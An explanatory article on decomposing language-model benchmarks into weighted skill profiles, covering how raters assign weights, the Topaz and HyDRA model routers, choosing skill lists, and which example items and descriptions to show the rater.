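# Decomposing a language model benchmark into weighted skills: how skill profiles are built and what they show

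## What a skill profile of a benchmark is

A skill profile of a benchmark is a set of weights that gives the importance of each skill, from a fixed list, for doing well on that benchmark. A benchmark is a standard test of language models, with a fixed set of questions or tasks (its items) and a rule for scoring the answers. It usually gives each model a single score, such as the percentage of items answered correctly. This score is useful for ranking models but shows little about what they are good at. A skill profile is meant to recover some of that detail by splitting the benchmark into named skills such as logical reasoning, factual knowledge or tool use.

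GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), two independent experts both answered each question correctly, while most of the non-experts who tried it got it wrong. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both score 91.67%, Llama 4 Maverick scores 69.44% and Mistral Small 3.1 scores 44.19%. Vals AI tells each model to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase that names a letter, and a program then looks for that letter. The reasoning isn't graded, so a model gets full marks for a lucky guess and none for good reasoning that ends in the wrong letter.

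The best models now score about 95% on GPQA, so it barely separates them. Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as "clearly saturated". The older scores can still be used in calculations.

*Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) gave GPQA Diamond a weight of .45 for logical reasoning, .35 for factual knowledge and .20 for mathematical reasoning. The other five skills in the paper's taxonomy, or list of skills, are code generation, tool use, writing quality, instruction following and summarization, and each has a weight of zero. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so $\sum_s w_{b,s} = 1$, where $w_{b,s}$ is the weight of skill $s$ in benchmark $b$. The rater, meaning the person or language model that assigns the weights, was Gemini 3.0 Flash, which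 worked from a short description of the benchmark and a few example items.

The split looks plausible from one sample question, which gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell the states apart. Answering it requires knowing that a short-lived state has a blurred energy, inferring that the shorter-lived state sets the limit because its blur is larger, and doing a small calculation. Another question, which Vals AI shows to models as a worked example, concerns inheritance through mitochondria and requires recall and a short inference but no arithmetic. The weights are the rater's overall judgement of such mixtures, not a count of questions, so the .45 for logic does not mean that 45% of the items test logic, or that a model with no grasp of logic would lose 45% of its marks.

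The weights raise a question of construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the ability its users think it measures. A GPQA Diamond result can be evidence about a model's logical reasoning only if differences in logical reasoning affect the result.

### Benchmarks, models and tasks

Okamoto and colleagues' system, Topaz, uses the same eight skills to describe benchmarks, models and tasks, so the numbers for the three are easy to mix up.

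| Name | What it describes | Example from Topaz | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill profile | A benchmark | GPQA Diamond: logic .45, facts .35, mathematics .20 | A rater judges the benchmark |
| Model skill score | A model | Mistral Small 3.1: logic .578, facts .704, mathematics .506 | A calculation from benchmark scores and skill profiles |
| Skill requirements | A task | Calculating a refund: logic .40, mathematics .40, instruction following .20 | A rater judges a description of the task |

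Mistral's logic score of .578 depends on how it did on every benchmark that gives logic some weight. A model's skill scores do not add up to 1: Gemini 3 Pro has .988 for logic and .999 for both factual knowledge and mathematics. A score near 1 means that a model came close to the best of the five compared, which can still be some way short of perfect.

A task's requirements have the same form as a benchmark's profile, and a rater produces them in nearly the same way, though the rater may have only a sentence from a developer's plan to work from instead of a benchmark's items and results. Neither set of weights measures difficulty. Calculating a refund and passing GPQA Diamond have similar weights on logic (.40 and .45), though few people would call them equally hard. Topaz therefore stores a separate complexity figure for each task, relative to the other tasks in the same workflow. The figure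 is .80 for the refund calculation and .25 for sorting incoming support tickets.

Skill numbers can also include difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates how much of each ability an item demands on a scale from 0 to 5 or more, and places the abilities of AI systems on the same scale. In the paper's illustration, a system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system should fail because the item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2, and its strong third ability does not make up for this. Making this prediction requires separate lists for demands and abilities.

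Published papers also use the term "skill profile" for models. Okamoto and colleagues write of "model skill profiles", and *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill profiles" for ability estimates of 3,811 language models. It is safer to use "profile" only for benchmarks and "skill scores" for models.

### Topaz and HyDRA

Two systems have enough published numbers for a reader to reproduce their calculations. Both are routers, programs that pick a language model for each job, using a cheap model when it can do the job and an expensive one otherwise.

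Okamoto and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology introduced Topaz in April 2026. They designed it for agentic workflows, in which software splits a job into subtasks and hands each one to a model, and they wanted developers to be able to see why a subtask went to a particular model. Topaz uses eight skills, ten benchmarks and five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.1. The benchmark scores come from public leaderboards in February 2026, and developers can recompute the skill scores in a spreadsheet. Okamoto and colleagues demonstrated Topaz by routing the six subtasks of a customer-support workflow. They show which models it picked but leave to future work whether the routing improved the workflow's results.

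HyDRA is a production system. Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, built it at Microsoft for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and described it in May 2026. It chooses the model for Copilot's chat in the VS Code editor whenever users leave that choice on automatic. HyDRA has four skills (reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use) and draws on four benchmark suites:

- SWE-Bench Verified, with real bugs from software projects
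- LiveCodeBench, with competitive programming problems
- BigCodeBench, another test of code generation
- τ²-Bench, with conversations in airline and retail settings

The team splits three of the suites by difficulty or setting, so there are nine sets of weights in all.

The design keeps benchmark weights, model capabilities and query requirements separate. A small neural network reads the user's message and estimates how much of each skill it requires. A configuration file lists each model's capabilities, which the team computes from benchmark scores and from weights assigned by a panel of language models. Once the team has a new model's benchmark results, it can add the model by editing this file, without retraining the network. In four months of operation, the team added six models and removed three this way.

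HyDRA rates each skill separately, so its weights can add up to more than 1. For the hardest tier of LiveCodeBench, they are .925 for reasoning, .725 for debugging and .633 for code generation, which total well over 1. In Topaz, a skill can gain weight only if another loses some, so a weight of .45 means different things in the two systems.

### Why people want profiles

The main reason to build a skill profile is to choose a model, usually with cost in mind. Okamoto, Erol and Matlin (2026), in *Trust by Design*, a forerunner of Topaz, consider a financial application that could run on GPT-5 at $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for) or on Llama-3.3-70B at $0.88. They point out that a model with 85% overall accuracy might be excellent with numbers but weak at reasoning about time, which would make it suitable for some financial tasks and not others. Topaz turns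 this reasoning into a procedure for choosing a model for each task. When balancing cost and quality, it sends ticket sorting to Mistral Small 3.1 and technical diagnosis to Gemini 3 Pro, whose input tokens cost twenty times as much.

There is some evidence that skill information helps with such choices. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) sent each question to whichever of three models had done best on the relevant skills, and accuracy rose by up to 3.2% compared with using one of the models throughout. However, they labelled individual questions, which is much more precise than using a single set of weights for a whole benchmark. In Microsoft's live trial, with close to a million users in each group, there was no statistically significant loss of quality that users would notice. Garg and colleagues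 report savings of 7–20% in serving costs compared with always using the flagship model. These results are encouraging for the approach, but because the trial tested the whole router, they are little evidence of whether any particular benchmark weight is right.

Another reason to build a profile is to explain a score. Across the 12 benchmarks that Moayeri and colleagues studied, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored within 0.4% of one another, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. A benchmark's name also doesn't reliably show which abilities its score depends on. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) disabled selected parameters in three models to estimate how much each of ten abilities contributed to performance on ten benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks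 drew on several abilities, and datasets with similar labels drew on different mixtures of them.

The last use of skill profiles is finding gaps in a set of tests. Of Topaz's ten benchmarks, nine have some weight on logical reasoning, but only SearchArena, in which people vote on the answers of models that can search the web, has any on summarization. A developer who needs a model to summarize long complaints would learn from the profiles that the summarization score comes from a single test, which is rather different from that task. Profiles can also show problems within a single benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks do not cover the full range of the ability their designers claimed to measure, or also require abilities the designers did not intend to test.

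### Where the idea comes from

Educational testing had the main ideas behind skill profiles long before language models existed. A test blueprint sets out, before anyone writes a question, how much of an exam goes to each topic or skill. A Q-matrix is a table with a row for each item, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. Arda and colleagues applied the Q-matrix to language models, using 9,523 items and 100 skills. A skill profile is like a blueprint in form, but the rater makes it afterwards, for a test that somebody else designed.

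Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, applied this kind of table to AI benchmarks on a large scale. They wanted to know which occupations were most exposed to AI research, but work tasks and benchmarks were too different to match directly. No job in their data requires playing chess, for example, but a program needs memory and planning to play chess well, and many jobs require those abilities too. They therefore linked tasks to benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities. For each of 328 benchmarks, AI researchers entered a 1 for every ability that was "absolutely necessary" to solve it, and a multidisciplinary group did the same for 59 work tasks. They then counted benchmarks per ability to measure where research effort was going, but did not calculate skill scores for models.

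Tolan and colleagues wrote about "abilities" rather than "skills" because they used "skills" for things that also depend on experience and knowledge of a domain. Later work mostly dropped the distinction. Topaz, for example, lists factual knowledge alongside logical reasoning.

Later work labelled individual items. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defined 12 skills and collected 1,740 items from 122 datasets. GPT-4 picked the three most important skills for each item, and human labellers accepted about 95% of its choices on a sample of 200 items. Human or model evaluators graded the answers from 1 to 5 on each item's three skills. For Skill-Slices, Moayeri and colleagues had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and name the skill behind each step, without choosing from a fixed list. This produced 128,000 different skill names, 278 of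 which applied to at least 100 items each.

Topaz returned to rating whole benchmarks against a short fixed list of skills, as in Tolan and colleagues' table, but it used a language model instead of researchers and graded weights instead of ones and zeros. The method needs one judgement per benchmark, where Skill-Slices needed tens of thousands. However, it doesn't capture differences between the items of a benchmark, so the quantum-state question and the mitochondria question both count as .45 logic, .35 facts and .20 mathematics.

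## Choosing the list of skills

A rater can only give weight to skills on the list. Okamoto and colleagues told Topaz's rater to use "these and ONLY these" skills. If a benchmark requires a skill that the list lacks, the profile either omits it or counts it under another skill, however carefully the rater assigns the weights.

### What makes a list usable

Annotators need skill definitions that they can all apply in the same way. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) set the criterion that annotators should be able to identify a skill, distinguish it from similar skills and apply it consistently. A skill's name is rarely enough for this, because the same word can have other meanings. "Attention", for example, is both a psychological ability and a standard component of language models, so the team told annotators not to count a paper as being about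 attention merely because it used the word. Even with rules like this, two experts who independently labelled 50 papers did not fully agree. Their Cohen's kappa was .70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Raters may find it harder to agree on broad skills than on narrow ones. Garg and colleagues had three people rate each of 3,819 requests to Copilot on HyDRA's four skills. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was lowest for reasoning (.48) and highest for tool use (.63). Topaz's rater received a description of each skill, but the paper prints only the names, so anyone repeating the ratings has to guess what counts as logical reasoning.

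The skills should also overlap as little as possible, and together they should cover what the benchmarks demand. Finally, each skill needs several benchmarks behind it, which is easy to check by counting. For Topaz, the published weights give these totals:

| Skill | Benchmarks with some weight on it | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 9 | 2.65 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6 | 2.30 |
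| Factual knowledge | 5 | 1.50 |
| Tool use | 3 | 1.30 |
| Code generation | 2 | .80 |
| Instruction following | 3 | .60 |
| Writing quality | 2 | .55 |
| Summarization | 1 | .30 |

A skill score in Topaz is a weighted average of benchmark scores, so if only one benchmark measures a skill, its weight cancels out. SearchArena is the only benchmark that measures summarization, so the summarization scores are the SearchArena scores divided by the best one. They would be the same whether SearchArena's weight on summarization were .05 or .90.

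A longer list of skills covers more, but with the same benchmarks there is less evidence for each skill on average. Topaz's ten benchmarks have 31 non-zero weights in total. If the list had 91 skills, those 31 weights would leave at least 60 skills without a benchmark.

### Lists of 4, 8 and 91 skills

| | HyDRA | Topaz | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 skills | 8 skills | 14 domains with 91 subskills |
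| Starting point | The work of a coding assistant | Common abilities and uses of language models | Human cognitive science |
| Describes | Benchmarks, models and user requests | Benchmarks, models and subtasks | Research papers |
| Examples | Debugging, tool use | Factual knowledge, summarization | Working memory, deductive reasoning |
| No skill or domain for | Factual knowledge, vision | Debugging, vision | Mathematics, coding, factual knowledge |

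HyDRA's list is short because the system only has to handle programming. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that using the method elsewhere would mean choosing new skills and relabelling the data. Topaz's list is more general, but it mixes abilities with tasks. Logical reasoning is an ability that many tasks need, while summarization is a task, and doing it well takes some reasoning, writing and instruction following. The mix suits developers, who think about their software in terms of tasks, but it makes overlap between the skills almost certain.

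Fang and colleagues, at Fudan University, published their list in July 2026. They started with abilities that recur in psychology and neuroscience textbooks, and ten research assistants then searched fifty years of literature on how to define and test them. The team dropped abilities with no counterpart in a language model's behaviour, such as fine motor control, and arranged the remaining 14 domains in three layers. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer builds on these and contains language, reasoning, emotion and understanding other minds. The top layer contains abilities that combine many others, such as planning and moral reasoning.

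The team used the list to map research on language models. Three models labelled each of the 31,505 papers screened, and a fourth settled the 8,583 cases where they disagreed too much. The map helps identify gaps in the research. For example, six of the domains, including emotion and moral reasoning, were a main subject in fewer than 2% of the relevant papers.

The list is less suited to weighting existing benchmarks. Topaz weights GPQA Diamond as .45 logic, .35 factual knowledge and .20 mathematics. Logic would fit under reasoning, but the list has no domain for factual knowledge or mathematics. Its memory domain covers working memory, personal experiences, procedures and intended actions, but not general facts. A rater might well put nearly everything under reasoning, which would make the profile less informative than Topaz's three weights.

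The right number of skills also depends on how much data there is for each one. Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales and Arda and colleagues use 100 discovered skills, but both label individual items, which gives them far more data than a handful of whole benchmarks would.

### A missing skill: MMMU and MMLU-Pro

MMMU has 11,500 college-level questions from exams and textbooks, with images such as charts, diagrams, chemical structures and sheet music. MMLU-Pro also covers many academic subjects, but only in text. Topaz gives the two benchmarks the same profile: mathematics .30, logic .30 and facts .40. The paper mentions MMMU's images, but the list has no visual skill. Because the weights must add up to 1, whatever share belonged to vision went to the other three skills.

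This affects the models' scores. MMMU supplies .40 of the total weight of 1.50 on factual knowledge, or 27%. Suppose a model is strong on facts but weak at reading diagrams, and this lowers its MMMU score by .10 relative to the best model. Its factual knowledge score then falls by .10 × .40/1.50 = .027, its mathematics score by .013 and its logic score by .011. These changes are small, but GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only .026 on factual knowledge (.981 to .955). Weakness at reading diagrams could therefore erase a lead of that size. Topaz would use the lower score even for a support ticket with no images.

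Adding a visual skill is of limited help because MMMU's single result mixes vision with everything else. If the rater gave the new skill a weight of .30 and reduced the other weights in proportion, to .21, .21 and .28, MMMU would still supply 20% of the factual knowledge score. MMMU would also be the new skill's only benchmark, which is the same problem summarization has. A developer who needs a visual skill should add at least one more visual benchmark. A developer who doesn't need one could leave out MMMU, since MMLU-Pro covers similar material in text.

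HyDRA's list of skills doesn't include vision. If a request includes an image, the system first removes every model that can't accept one, then matches the remaining models to the text of the request. This keeps vision separate from the other skills, but it treats all models that accept images as equally good at reading them. Garg and colleagues plan to add a vision skill in a later version.

Including "other" on the list is an easy way to notice a missing skill. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) did this in *STaD* when they labelled the steps of mathematics and scheduling problems, and they treated a large share of "other" labels as a weakness in a list. Topaz's rater could have used such an entry for MMMU's images.

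### When skills overlap

A solution to a competition geometry problem consists largely of deductions, which a rater could call logic, mathematics or both. Topaz's rater gave MATH-500 and AIME 2024, two sets of competition problems, .70 for mathematics and .30 for logic. Without the definitions of the two skills, it is hard to say why the split shouldn't be .90 and .10. The split matters because these two benchmarks supply 23% of the total weight on logic. In Topaz, all six benchmarks with some weight on mathematics also have some on logic.

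When a rater can't separate two skills, the weighting rule affects how it counts the ability they share. If the weights must add up to 1, the rater has to divide the weight between the two skills, and neither weight shows how important the shared ability is. If it rates each skill separately, it can give both a high weight, which counts the shared ability twice.

HyDRA's weights seem to count the same thing twice. Seven of its nine sets of weights cover both reasoning and debugging, and those seven rank in the same order on both skills, from the easiest tier of LiveCodeBench (.317 for reasoning and .350 for debugging) to the hardest (.925 and .725). The panel of models that assigned the weights may have been partly rating difficulty for both skills.

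The overlap is even clearer in the scores that HyDRA uses for its models:

| Model | Reasoning | Code generation | Debugging | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .72 | .79 | .69 | .43 |
| GPT-5.4 | .65 | .71 | .63 | .28 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | .62 | .77 | .67 | .10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .43 | .39 | .33 | .02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .29 | .02 | .00 | .12 |

The five models rank in the same order on code generation and debugging, so the debugging score adds very little information. Tool use adds more, because Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly beats GPT-5.3 Codex on it despite being far behind on the other three skills. This is because code generation and debugging draw on the same three suites with similar weights, while tool use also draws on the airline and retail conversations of τ²-Bench. Better definitions alone wouldn't separate code generation from debugging. HyDRA would need a benchmark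 that requires one skill without the other, such as finding faults in code without repairing them.

If a skill list omits debugging, the weights of the listed skills have to cover any debugging that a benchmark requires. Topaz leaves debugging off its list and weights SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bugs, as .40 logic, .30 code generation and .30 tool use. HyDRA's weights for the middle tier of the same benchmark, scaled to add up to 1, are .32 for reasoning, .25 for tool use, .24 for debugging and .19 for code generation. Different raters produced the two profiles, so the different skill lists may not explain the whole difference.

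Skills in longer lists also overlap. Fang and colleagues place understanding negation and entailment under language and drawing necessary conclusions under reasoning, though a logic puzzle usually needs both. Of the papers with reasoning as a main subject, 55% also had language meaning as a main subject. This overlap is harmless when a paper can have several labels, but a rater dividing a fixed total among the skills would have to choose between them. The definitions should therefore settle borderline cases in advance, for example by counting all deductions within a mathematical problem as mathematics. If raters still can't separate two skills, it is better to merge them.

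### How many skills are enough

Garg and colleagues compared HyDRA with versions retrained to use one, two or three skills. They tested each on the 500 problems of SWE-Bench Verified and measured savings relative to always using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solves 74.2% of the problems.

| Skills | Problems solved | Cost savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.0% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 55.5% |
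| 4 | 74.0% | 54.1% |

The versions with more skills also cost more to run, so the extra skills may not explain the improvement. Each version ran at its own setting of the trade-off between cost and quality. At another setting, the four-skill version saves the same 72.5% as the one-skill version and solves 71.0% of the problems, only four more than the one-skill version. Garg and colleagues call the savings in the table comparable, which seems inconsistent with a drop of 18 percentage points. The table also doesn't list the skills that each smaller version kept.

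Garg and colleagues are more careful about a second test, on requests to Copilot. The versions with one to three skills achieved 76.9–77.2% of the quality of a perfect router, and the four-skill version achieved 80.6%. Garg and colleagues warn that the 80.6% figure comes from a different test setup and isn't directly comparable with the others. They also warn against comparing results between the two tests, which use different baselines.

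They defend using four skills mainly by arguing that SWE-Bench Verified is a poor test of the benefit, because almost all its problems need reasoning and code in similar proportions. They expect the extra skills to matter more when requests vary and some models are specialists. That is plausible, but neither comparison tests it. The scores above also suggest that HyDRA has closer to three distinct skills than four.

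An and colleagues, at IBM Research, asked instead how many skills it takes to describe problems well. For each of three benchmarks, they had a model draft lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 skills and made four checks:

- whether the problems used the skills fairly evenly
- how many steps fell under "other"
- whether the skills were too broad or too specific
- whether any skills meant nearly the same thing

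In one problem, the task is to count how many half-hour meetings would fit into two people's calendars. With a list of 5 skills, finding the shared free time, listing the possible meetings and counting them all came under "duration arithmetic". With 20, finding the shared time was a separate skill. The list of 40 made the same distinction more wordily, and some of its skills were near-duplicates. The team chose 20 skills for this benchmark and for difficult competition mathematics, but 40 for grade-school word problems, so harder material doesn't necessarily need a longer list. These lists describe steps within a single benchmark, and a list for weighting ten whole benchmarks has to be much shorter.

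### Letting the skills emerge

Researchers can also start without a list. In *Trust by Design*, Okamoto and colleagues proposed BELLA, in which one language model acts as a critic. The critic reads a task, a reference solution and another model's answer, then names the skills the answer demonstrates, the skills it lacks and how much each one mattered. Software then groups similar phrases, so that "accurate arithmetic" and "mathematical computation" can become one skill, and names each group. A model's score on a skill is how often it demonstrated that skill on the items that required it.

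The main advantage is that the critic can identify skills nobody thought of beforehand. If a model misread a chart in MMMU, for example, the critic could name chart reading as the missing skill. The method can also pick up skills that matter in a particular field, such as reasoning about the timing of market events in finance. But it takes much more work. For five models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the critic would have to read 990 answers, while Topaz needs a single rating.

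The bigger worry is that a second run may group the phrases differently. A skill with the same name could then mean something else, and a new model's scores would not be directly comparable with the old ones. Okamoto and colleagues presented the design of BELLA without results and listed its stability across runs among the things still to test.

Evidence from related methods is mixed. Moayeri and colleagues had other models check a sample of the labels behind their 128,000 skill names, and these models judged 94% of the labels relevant. A smaller check by people gave a similar result. But the list wasn't usable until the team merged near-identical names such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation", which had been listed as separate skills.

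*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) directly tested the stability of a method in which a language model compares the reasoning of two other models and names features that distinguish them. Five runs produced 93 features in total. The wording varied, but most themes appeared in at least four runs. This is encouraging for BELLA, though the features describe styles of reasoning rather than the skills a benchmark requires.

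The result also depends on what the software groups. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) grouped models' solutions to mathematics problems by their text, and 81.8% of the clusters matched a single topic. When it grouped the same solutions by the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it works, 36.9% did, and the clusters followed the method of solution instead. Both are reasonable ways to divide up mathematics, so a list derived from data is not automatically more objective than one that somebody wrote. Grouping models by their scores would give another set of dimensions, without names.

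A sensible compromise is to let a model draft the list and then fix it. An and colleagues did roughly this. They sorted similar problems into 40 groups, had a model propose skills from one typical problem per group, and then assigned every step to a skill on the resulting list. For a profile of whole benchmarks, a person should still edit the draft, write rules for borderline cases and count how many benchmarks would fall under each skill.

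## Giving the rater descriptions and example items

After choosing the skills, whoever builds the profile must decide what to show the rater. Okamoto and colleagues' prompt for Topaz's rater has fields for a benchmark's name, description and, optionally, up to five example items. It has no separate field for reference answers or the scoring rule, so the rater could learn about these only from the description, the items or its own memory. Okamoto and colleagues nevertheless write that the weights take account of each benchmark's "evaluation criteria".

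### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What a rater can learn from it | What the rater can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Which benchmark it is, and so whatever the rater remembers about it | Everything, if the benchmark is new or obscure |
| Description | What the authors meant to test | Abilities that the authors didn't mean to test |
| Example items | What a model has to read and do | Kinds of item outside the sample |
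| Reference answers | The knowledge and steps behind a correct answer | Other ways to reach it |
| Scoring rule | What earns credit | What the items are like |

Example items can show a rater skills that a benchmark's description may not. One item in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. The research institute Ai2 points out in *BenchMIRT* (2026) that to answer it, a model has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence, as well as avoid assumptions about age. A rater who had only BBQ's description might think only of stereotypes.

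Reference answers help show how much work an item involves. According to Topaz's description of SWE-bench, models must navigate large codebases and write fixes that span several files. In one item, the web framework Django wrongly accepts usernames that end in a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the reference fix, which changes the end of a search pattern in two places in a single file. The item therefore depends more on knowing how such patterns work than on writing code. Other items need longer fixes, but a rater can't easily tell which from the bug reports alone.

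The scoring rule can change what a benchmark measures. WMDP's questions cover dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a rater who saw only the questions would give most of the weight to factual knowledge. In the version Ai2 used, however, a model earns credit for refusing or failing to supply that knowledge, so knowing more can lower its score. Topaz's weights can't represent this effect because they can't be negative.

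Scoring can also depend on things that no skill on the list covers. In SWE-bench Verified, a fix counts as correct only if it passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of these, the tests required particular details of the code. In one case they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem text never mentions, so a working fix without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem text didn't ask for. Including other faults, OpenAI found flaws in 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. A rater who knew only the problem texts would have no reason to suspect these flaws.

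Each example item is therefore worth showing with its reference answer and a sentence on how answers earn credit. For GPQA Diamond, the rater would learn from that sentence that only the final letter counts.

### How many items to show

If a share $p$ of the items require a skill, and the rater sees $n$ items picked at random, the chance that none of them requires the skill is about $(1-p)^n$. If 10% of items require the skill, a random sample of five includes none of them with probability $.9^5 = .59$. For a 95% chance of including at least one, $.9^n$ must be at most $.05$, which gives $n \ge \ln .05 / \ln .9 = 28.4$, so the rater needs to see at least 29 items.

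| Share of items that need the skill | Chance that five items miss it | Items for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |

Missing a skill that 10% of items need may not matter much, since Okamoto and colleagues told the rater to concentrate on the dominant skills. Missing one that 30% of items need is more serious, and would happen about one time in six. Five items also give only a rough idea of proportions. If 10% of items need a skill, there is a 33% chance that exactly one of the five will need it, which makes the skill look twice as common as it is.

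In WildJailbreak, for example, most items are harmful requests in disguise, which a model should refuse. The rest are harmless requests that a model should answer, and they test whether it refuses too often. Ai2 counts 250 harmless requests among 2,250 items, or 11%, and finds that they behave differently from the harmful ones. The probability that five random items include no harmless requests is $(2000/2250)^5 = .55$. If they include none, a model could get full marks on the items the rater sees by refusing everything. The original paper, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), describes 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, which would raise the probability to .61.

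A random sample of 26 items would probably include a harmless request, but the benchmark already labels its harmful and harmless subsets, so the builder can cover both with one item from each. The builder also has to tell the rater how large each subset is, because one item of each kind would otherwise suggest an even split. Each item should also come with its expected response, because WildJailbreak's harmless requests are deliberately written to resemble the harmful ones, and a rater could easily mistake one for the other.

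Sampling by subset is most useful when a small subset needs different skills. XSTest, another safety benchmark, is half harmful requests and half harmless ones that models tend to refuse. Five random items would all come from the same half only 6% of the time, so random sampling works fairly well there. HarmBench mixes ordinary harmful requests, requests with additional context and requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, so taking an item of each type is safer.

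Subsets by subject may be less helpful. MMMU covers 30 subjects, and five example items can represent at most five of them. A builder would do better to choose items with different kinds of image, which are more likely to require different skills. AIME 2024 has only 15 problems, so the rater can read them all. If a large benchmark has no useful subsets, the builder can show the rater a few dozen random items or have every item labelled.

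Okamoto and colleagues don't explain how they chose their example items. This matters because the first five items in a file, or the examples in a benchmark's paper, are not a random sample. If a file lists all the harmful requests first, its first five items will all be harmful.

### Describing the right version

Topaz's paper prints descriptions of ten benchmarks, and two of them are for different versions from the ones in its table of weights:

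| Benchmark | Version in the printed description | Version with the weights and scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Full set, 2,294 problems | SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems |
| GPQA | Full set, 448 questions | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions |

The smaller versions are not random samples of the larger ones. To make SWE-bench Verified, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers checking each, and removed those with unclear instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI later found that they missed many such problems, but the full set should still have more of them, so a rater thinking of the full set might give more weight to working out what a vague request means. Topaz's description of GPQA also includes the 65% score of experts with PhDs, but that figure is for the full set. Diamond contains only questions that both experts answered correctly.

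The printed text may differ from what the rater received. Okamoto and colleagues might have used other descriptions in the prompt, or put "SWE-bench Verified" in its name field. They might also have taken the example items from the right versions. If they instead drew the items at random from the full sets, only about one in five SWE-bench items would belong to Verified, and about two in five GPQA items to Diamond.

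The mismatch might barely affect the weights, because both versions of GPQA test graduate-level science, but a reader can't check this without the exact prompt. Anyone publishing a profile should keep the full text the rater saw, including the items, with the benchmark's version and the source of its scores. This is especially important for LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding problems. Its description in Topaz's paper also covers repairing code and predicting what code will do, so a builder should check that the leaderboard score includes these tasks.

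### Rating from memory

A language model that recognizes a benchmark's name may be able to rate it without using the description or the items. Its training data probably included papers and discussions about any famous benchmark, and may have included the items themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which have had only the first stage of training, for leaked items from 20 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, MATH-500 and GPQA. It found that leakage had become sharply worse within a month.

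OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what other models had memorized from SWE-bench Verified. Given only the ID of the Django username problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem text and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI presented its clearest cases, so this doesn't show how often such recall happens. But Gemini 3 Flash also rated Topaz's benchmarks, and it may well have had more information about SWE-bench than the prompt provided.

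Memory can improve a rating, because a model that remembers hundreds of items has more evidence than one that sees only five. But nobody can check what the model remembered. It may recall a different version of the benchmark, or repeat the benchmark's reputation as a test of reasoning. The model also has much less evidence for rating a new benchmark than a famous one, even if the builder uses the same prompt for both.

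Skill names can have a similar influence. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) had two small models sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 defined categories. The models did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with generic ones or swapped them so that each name had another category's definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested one of these models, Mistral-7B, on three political datasets. It followed the swapped definitions 3–13% of the time and the names' original meanings 21–56% of the time. Most of its other answers matched neither.

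A rater might likewise apply its own idea of "logical reasoning" instead of the definition in the prompt. Newer and larger models may follow definitions better, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to Topaz. A builder can test for this by renaming the skills A, B and C, keeping their definitions, and checking whether the weights change.

Mishra and colleagues also gave models example texts with their categories filled in. When the researchers changed those categories, the models' answers shifted towards the new ones. Unlike these examples, the example items in Topaz's prompt have no weights attached. But if a builder includes a finished profile as an example answer, the rater will probably imitate it.

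### Comparing names, descriptions and items

To find out which evidence a rater uses, a builder can have it rate the same benchmark in four ways:

- from the name alone
- from the description alone, without the name
- from example items alone, without the name
- from the full prompt

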